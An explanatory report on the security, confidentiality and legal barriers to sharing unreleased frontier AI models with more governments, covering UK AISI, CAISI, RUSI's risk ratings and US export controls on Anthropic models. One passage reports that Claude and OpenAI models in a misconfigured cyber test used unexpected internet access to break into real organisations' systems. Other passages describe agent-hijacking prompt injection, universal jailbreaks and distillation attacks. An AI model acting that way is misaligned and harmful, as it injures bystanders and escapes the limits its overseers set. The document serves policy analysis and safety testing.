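# Security and confidentiality barriers to sharing unreleased frontier AI models with more governments

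## Who tests frontier models before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer, usually an American company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, can let outsiders use it before offering it to customers. A few governments have this pre-release access. Their specialists spend days or weeks testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether a determined user could get past its safeguards.

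The two main government testers are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but having an institute does not guarantee access to models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from general release because of the model's hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

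### The British and American testers

The British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, put an initial £100 million into it, and made it permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the institute's limits. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release one. It also got no power to demand models. The leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and ministers wrote only that they would seek the same for the institute. The paper offered other countries a share in the institute's results "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately".

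The AI Security Institute is well funded by the standards of this field. DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for it for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the trade association techUK listed the same sum after the budget in *Budget Bytes* (2026). According to its website, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, who come from technology companies, universities and the intelligence services. Those below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year, far less than the AI companies pay. The institute's directors in late 2026 are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who used that title in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

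CAISI has a similar origin and much less money. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, says they cover major new models before and after public release. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that usually has no legal force. The technology journalist Fiona Jackson (2024) described both as non-binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

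In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

Six months later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, a budget of about $10 million a year (roughly one-eighth of the British institute's) and another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government had hired and fired one director within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office that oversees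 the centre, became acting director, as Financial Express reported in *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

The centre has also stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften results to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. The end of publication is easier to check than the reporting line, which rests on those two officials' account. It also matters more abroad, because foreign governments that used to read CAISI's results now have no new ones.

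### From agreement to report

Before a test begins, the developer and the tester complete paperwork that covers confidentiality for both sides. The developer wants to keep its unreleased product secret, and the tester wants to keep its questions secret. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in 2025, asks for guarantees that developers will not log testers' queries, because a company that knew the questions could compromise the test. The American agreements also allow work in classified facilities and the participation of evaluators from other parts of government.

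Most of a model's value lies in its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Outside testers therefore usually work through an API (application programming interface), sending queries to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Testers vary in how much of the model's inner workings they can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds an intermediate kind, "de facto white-box".

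| Access | What the tester can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The weights and all internal signals |
| Grey-box | Also read some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | The weights and most internal signals |
| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model indirectly, without copying its weights | The only copy of the weights |
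| White-box | See the weights and internal signals and retrain the model, often with development documents to hand | Nothing in the model itself |

Charnock and colleagues write that external evaluators often get only the first of these, but the model they test can differ from the one customers use. UK AISI asks for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch other safeguards off. Otherwise, the model could refuse a request and testers could miss an ability that a more skilled attacker would find. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for the same reason. Government testers may therefore have a more dangerous model than the one on sale, which is part of why developers choose their testers carefully.

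Accounts differ on how much the British institute sees beyond the model. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and build their top models, but the institute claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if developers explain their safety work and withhold their training methods, but neither source confirms this.

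The tests that take the least work are automated question sets, in which a second AI model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Other tests give the model tools and a task, such as finding a hidden piece of text, called a "flag", inside a target computer. In red teaming, human specialists try to talk the model into helping with a crime or try to break its safeguards. The slowest studies compare people working with the model against people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. UK AISI sorted these tests into three tiers. The lightest takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and the deepest can take several weeks.

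Testers often have less time than that. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too short to complete even the lightest tier of testing on the institute's own timetable. Institute staff therefore design the tests, get them approved and draft the form of the report before the model arrives. They work in separate groups on a need-to-know basis, with one code name for each main company and another for each testing exercise.

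Results go first to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to launch. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told The New York Times that the companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so the public sees only part of it. Its published work can still be quite specific. The main test in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published six days after Anthropic announced the model, was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against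 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not claim that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The institute gave defenders only general advice, which was to install updates, control access and keep logs. A foreign official who read the evaluation would know roughly how dangerous the model was, but not which of his own government's systems it could break into.

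### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched a separate programme, *Project Glasswing*, which gave chosen organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The programme had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. None of the named launch partners was a government. Participants used the model through Anthropic's API and three cloud services, according to the programme's page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, so they did not need the weights.

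Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that the first group of roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before joining. In October it announced that existing members would move to a tier of its wider Cyber Verification Program.

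UK AISI and JPMorganChase both had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but for different purposes. UK AISI had evaluation access, which lets the recipient test a model's capabilities and safeguards. JPMorganChase had defensive-use access, which lets the recipient find and repair weaknesses in its own software. News reports often call both "access", but a government can easily have one without the other. A ministry with defensive-use access can learn which of its servers need repair, but it learns little about whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal. A testing institute with evaluation access can judge those safeguards, but its tests don't repair the ministry's servers.

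Pre-release access is also easy to confuse with restricted release, which is a launch limited to approved organisations. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "unreleased" but also set a price for partners to pay after the preview period, which makes it a restricted release. A government that misses the pre-release period before an ordinary launch can still sign up on the same day as everyone else, but a government that is not on the list for a restricted release gets no access.

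### Why other governments want early access

Governments want early access mostly to gain time. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. UK AISI's measurements also suggest a short lead. In October 2026 it reported on its home page that two recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that gets a model at the start of that period can search its tax and hospital systems for vulnerabilities before attackers have anything similar.

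On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect themselves after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, AFP reported. Earlier defensive-use access would have helped most. With evaluation access, officials would have learned that models could now find such flaws, but not where the flaws were.

They also want evidence that does not come from the developers. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times. DSIT said in 2023 that only governments can test for some national security dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Other countries could in principle rely on British or American results, but CAISI publishes nothing and UK AISI keeps much of its work private. UK AISI does brief allied governments, but other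 governments have little beyond the developers' own reports.

Five barriers keep most governments from testing frontier models before release. Developers fear that a tester might steal a model or leak what it learns, and that trade secrets might reach competitors. Government testers differ widely in how well they can protect what a company gives them, and many have no legal agreement that would let a company share it. Finally, a developer's home government can overrule a willing company. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and even Britain lost its early access for a time.

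## What a developer risks when outsiders test an unreleased model

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model risks exposing both the model and confidential information about it. Testers learn when the model might launch and where its safeguards fail, and some read internal documents about how the company protects it. The damage a leak could do depends mostly on what the tester had access to.

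In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sorted the risks by type of access. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank that had convened a taskforce of AI companies, evaluators and security specialists.

### The RUSI taskforce's risk ratings

The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on what makes outside testing risky, which risks come with each kind of access, and how to reduce them. Thirty-nine experts contributed through the workshops or individual consultations. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026.

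Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project, although the paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Google's. The paper's scope is a bigger limitation. Hurel and colleagues considered only private evaluation companies and independent researchers, and left out government regulators and law enforcement. Applying their ratings to UK AISI, or to a ministry in another country, is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe for the technical risks, because an API returns the same outputs whoever sends the queries, but less safe for the legal risks, because disclosure laws bind ministries but mostly not private firms.

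The paper has seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: an attacker gets a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on this one's outputs.
- Capability reconstruction: an attacker learns enough about the training methods and data to build something similar.
- Model manipulation: an attacker changes the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
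- Jailbreak or safety bypass: an attacker tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards, without changing it.
- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker steals a tester's login details.
- Access persistence: a tester's access stays open after the test has ended, and someone exploits it.

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as an outcome of the other risks, but they rate it too. They count six types of access in their summary and seven in the body, and their matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. A "high" rating means the access is the main means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks pairings they considered not applicable.

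| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
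| Configuration, such as the model's standing instructions | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

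Hurel and colleagues conclude that the power to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access. Queries and evaluation results carry the least risk overall, and most government testing consists of sending queries and writing up the results. But evaluation results are rated "high" for accidental exposure, and every government tester holds some because testing produces them.

The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. A rating describes how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how often attacks happen, so a company can't use the table to calculate an expected loss. The ratings also don't vary with the tester, so an institute with vetted staff and an isolated network gets the same "medium" as a start-up working from laptops. Such differences in testers' security may matter more than anything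 in the table to a company deciding which governments to trust.

### What can leak through an API

The worst loss would be the model's weights, because a thief who had them could also remove its safeguards. Testers who use an API do not receive the weights, so a thief would have to break into the developer's own computers. However, Hurel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use an ordinary tester's login to look for a way in.

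Hurel and colleagues' clearest case of leaked weights is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting access to the underlying files. Someone published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had vetted the recipients, but they could copy the files. If Meta had offered access only through an API, the researchers would not have received the weights. APIs also have gaps, and Hurel and colleagues cite work by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and others, who stole part of a commercial language model, though far less than a working copy.

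Distillation is the more realistic route to theft. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies ran more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step, which produced training material for another model. The figures and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and it has long argued for the export controls it says these campaigns undermine. In April 2026 the White House science office also formally accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

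None of these accounts belonged to a safety tester, and all the campaigns targeted models already on sale. A test of an unreleased model is shorter, and the developer knows who has the login. But even honest testing can expose a model, because it uses a lot of text. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. That is up to 875 million tokens for one model, including both what it reads and what it writes. The transcripts could be useful to a competitor even if the tester never meant to build an archive of them.

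Anthropic caught the campaigns by looking for repetitive prompts and matching request data across accounts. A developer that agrees to UK AISI's request not to log test queries would also lose much of its ability to detect distillation through a tester's account. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing test sessions, which would protect the model but make the test somewhat less secret.

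An unreleased model is also an attractive target because it is new. When Anthropic launched a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A competitor that moves this quickly to get a new model's outputs would presumably want them before launch too.

Leaked test results are a separate risk. Until the developer fixes the flaw, a report on a successful jailbreak amounts to instructions for repeating it. If the model is good at hacking, the transcripts may also contain unpatched vulnerabilities in other companies' software. Release plans are less dangerous but commercially sensitive, and testers need to know roughly when a model will arrive to prepare. Developers can also leak such details themselves. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the first news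 of Mythos came from a security lapse at Anthropic, which left details of the model in a publicly accessible database.

Someone who steals a tester's credentials gets the same access as the tester. In one of RUSI's examples, from August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce systems and used them to take large volumes of customer data. A thief with a government tester's login might reach the "helpful only" version of a model. The thief would lose access once the developer cancelled the login, but could do a good deal of harm before then.

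Only white-box access lets a tester copy the weights, study the model's full architecture or alter the model directly. Fear of losing the weights is therefore not a good reason to refuse an API test, though a developer may still have good reason to worry about the security of transcripts, jailbreaks and logins.

### Trade secrets and disclosure laws

Weights are computer files that a company can keep on its own machines. Trade secrets also include knowledge of how the company trains its models, what data it uses and how its safeguards work, and that knowledge can leak in a meeting or an email. The RUSI matrix lists this danger as capability reconstruction and rates it "high" only for testers who see training data. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused in 2025 of stealing information about the hardware and software behind Google's AI supercomputers.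 As an insider, he had access that no outside tester would have.

UK AISI's researchers say companies tell them nothing about training. If that is right, government testers may never see a developer's most valuable secrets. Testers do sometimes see how safeguards work, and that knowledge could be very useful to a criminal, though only slightly to a rival.

The RUSI matrix has no column for freedom-of-information laws, which have little to do with private evaluators but do affect government testers. Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A separate law makes it a crime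 for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. But the exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could demand test records that a journalist could not get.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also exempts trade secrets, but officials must weigh the exemption against the public interest in disclosure. Information a company supplied in confidence has stronger protection. India's Right to Information Act 2005 protects trade secrets unless a larger public interest justifies releasing them.

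Once a ministry holds a copy of a company's document, freedom-of-information laws can let an official, an information commissioner or a judge decide who may read it. Competitors can't get a model's secrets simply by asking, but the company may no longer control the decision, and it has to rely on another set of rules with every additional country. American trade-secret law also protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that gave documents to a foreign government without a confidentiality agreement could weaken its own case if they later leaked.

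Developers can reduce the risk of disclosure by letting testers read documents without keeping copies, since a ministry generally can't release what it doesn't hold. But the ministry still holds its own reports and transcripts, which may describe the weaknesses the developer wants to keep confidential.

### What developers gain from deeper access

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives an unusually specific account of what government testers found. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and websites on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version.

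CAISI found two new security flaws. At first its staff thought other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which text the AI reads contains instructions that it wrongly obeys. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

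UK AISI's work on biological misuse took longer and required deeper access. From May 2025 its staff tried to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in July and August. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous conversations. It switched off individual protections so they could test the others, and disabled the system that would have banned their accounts. Staff from the two organisations met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

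This testing produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led the developer to change the product, and others led it to retrain the filters that screen conversations. UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of harmful requests) now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

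Anthropic reported similar benefits. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, summarises tests in which UK AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to disguise harmful requests in code, and Anthropic changed the filters' design as a result.

These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present the partnerships favorably. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing, some of it with different partners, and those testers might have found some of the same flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that some failures would have been much harder to find without UK AISI's special access. A flaw that only a tester with such access can find is less urgent than one any customer could find, though others may discover it later.

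OpenAI's list does not include the weights. UK AISI could do this work with modified models, documents and the ability to switch individual protections on and off, which means deeper access can provide much of its benefit without the risk of losing the model. This supports the lead recommendation of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

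A tenth government might not find as much as the first two did. CAISI and UK AISI had specialists in biology and computer security, and a new institute might spend its first year repeating their tests. OpenAI's customers got the fixes whether or not their own governments had taken part. Each new tester adds some risk, while the benefit to the developer may shrink unless the newcomer brings skills that the others lack.

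### When outside partners have caused incidents

Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders in a private chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from another company, Mercor. At the time of the report, the group still had access and had used the model continuously for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks.

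Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, and don't implicate a government or a safety tester. However, the weak point was a contractor's environment, and government testers also use contractors.

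David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the chat group's success. A week later, an unnamed official told The Wall Street Journal that the White House did not want the number of organisations with access to grow from about 50 to 120, The Next Web reported. The official cited possible misuse and a shortage of computing power that might slow the government's own use of the model.

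A different kind of failure came to light in July 2026. Irregular, a company that specialises in testing AI models' hacking skills, had been running exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional network and find a flag. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, models used the internet to break into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular said its own investigation was continuing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

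The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic searched its records in late July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. The same testing environment also let OpenAI's models onto the internet, and one of them exploited a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) added that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other laboratories.

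In these cases, the tests harmed bystanders, and nothing leaked out of the models. The RUSI ratings do not cover this harm because Hurel and colleagues concentrated on what people do with access and set aside models that misbehave. The developer still has to answer for break-ins that its model committed on a partner's equipment. Irregular's specialist expertise did not prevent the mistake, and UK AISI had its own incident the same month. A government setting up a new testing institute could hardly promise a better record.

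### How the risk grows with each tester

A simple calculation shows why developers hesitate to add testers. The numbers are invented. Suppose that each tester has a 1% chance of a serious leak in any year, and that leaks are independent, meaning that one tester's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. A single tester then avoids a leak with probability 0.99, and *n* testers all avoid one with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is what remains:

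1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each tester independently has a 1% chance of leaking confidential information in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 2% with 2 testers, 10% with 10, and 26% with 30. The risk also grows with time, so ten testers working for three years also have about a 26% chance of at least one leak.

If one of the ten testers is careless and has a 10% chance of a leak, the total risk becomes 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.90), or about 18%, roughly the same as with 19 or 20 careful testers. Dropping the careless one reduces the risk to under 9%. On these numbers, a developer should worry less about how many governments it admits than about whether one of them has much weaker security than the rest.

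Leaks may not be independent, however. If ten institutes hired the same contractor, a single mistake could expose all of them, as one misconfigured environment at Irregular affected several AI companies. In the extreme case, where a mistake by that contractor is the only way any of them could leak, the yearly chance of at least one leak stays at 1%, but a leak would affect all ten.

One leak can also cause another. The chat group found Mythos partly with information stolen from Mercor, a separate company. A thief who wants a particular model will look for the tester with the poorest security, so a weak tester is more likely to leak when the others are strong. Assigning each tester a fixed chance of a leak ignores this, and probably understates the danger of admitting a weak one.

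The risk added by one more government also depends on how many recipients already have the model. Before a launch, when perhaps two governments have it, adding a third raises the risk of a leak by half. After a restricted release to some 200 organisations, as with Project Glasswing, the same invented 1% annual risk per recipient gives an 87% chance of at least one leak in a year, and adding one government raises that by about a tenth of a percentage point. Leak risk is therefore a much better reason for refusing pre-release access than for leaving a reasonably secure government off a list of 200. Each recipient can also pose a greater risk when given access for evaluation, since testers may have a version with fewer safeguards.

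### How long the secrets stay valuable

Critics can argue that tight restrictions protect very little because others soon catch up. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that two open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

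UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI abilities in general, based on outside data. An attacker who can wait half a year may therefore not need to steal anything. The open models are also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the longer attacks than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not at the frontier. AISI also warned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A later joint test by UK AISI and CAISI justified this caution. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 to become the strongest open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks, but it still trailed the leading American models by a wide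 margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*.

The gap may also be short partly because secrets leak. Anthropic claims that Chinese companies owe much of their apparent progress to distillation. If that is true, looser access could shorten the gap further, and critics can't assume it would be this short without leaks.

Even a four-month gap is worth protecting when defenders are using it to repair software. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as the Glasswing partners. But because the gap is short, a government would have to promise to protect a model's hacking abilities only for months, not decades. Most test results also lose their value once the developer has fixed the flaws. Training methods may stay valuable for longer because a company can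 reuse them in its next model, but government testers rarely need to see them.

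## The United States: a licence for foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Even if a developer accepts these risks, its home government can overrule it, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026. The Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

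### From objection to expansion

Anthropic and the administration were already on poor terms. The Department of Defense had named the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

At the end of April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that the AI adviser David Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was among the existing users. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not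 a constraint," in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and added that the company was discussing new participants with the government.

The reports describe an objection and mention no legal order, although some headlines called it a block. Five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion twice as large, to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said it had worked with its partners and the US government for several weeks beforehand, but did not explain what had happened to the White House's objection.

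Anthropic did not name the countries either. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*, which relied on the Financial Times, listed 14 of them:

- Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States and Britain
- France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden
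- Japan, South Korea and India

The places went to organisations based in these countries, mostly companies that run or supply critical infrastructure. Those named included Samsung, the payments network Swift, the settlement company Euroclear, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. All the access was for defensive use, so a country's appearance on the list did not mean that its government could test the model.

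On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on testing models before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The agencies would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary scheme for developers to share such models with the government.

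Under the scheme, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", who then use it to protect critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence for developing or distributing a model. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to require a licence.

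### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg saw the letter, and News Times carried Bloomberg's report, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

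US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation from outside the United States. The requirement therefore applied to a ministry in Paris and to a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa. It made no exception for allies or for safety testing.

An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* that the government acted because another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. The government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

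The other company was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The jailbreak was of Fable 5, the public model, but the same order also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards.

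Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same night, saying it was complying but disagreed. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, companies would have to stop releasing new ones. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

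The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers. It said it had about 90 minutes to comply, Outlook Business reported, and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Many people also reached the models through other companies' products. Anthropic could see which company was sending the queries, but not necessarily each user's citizenship.

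In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. He offers no evidence for this, and the practical difficulty is enough to explain the shutdown.

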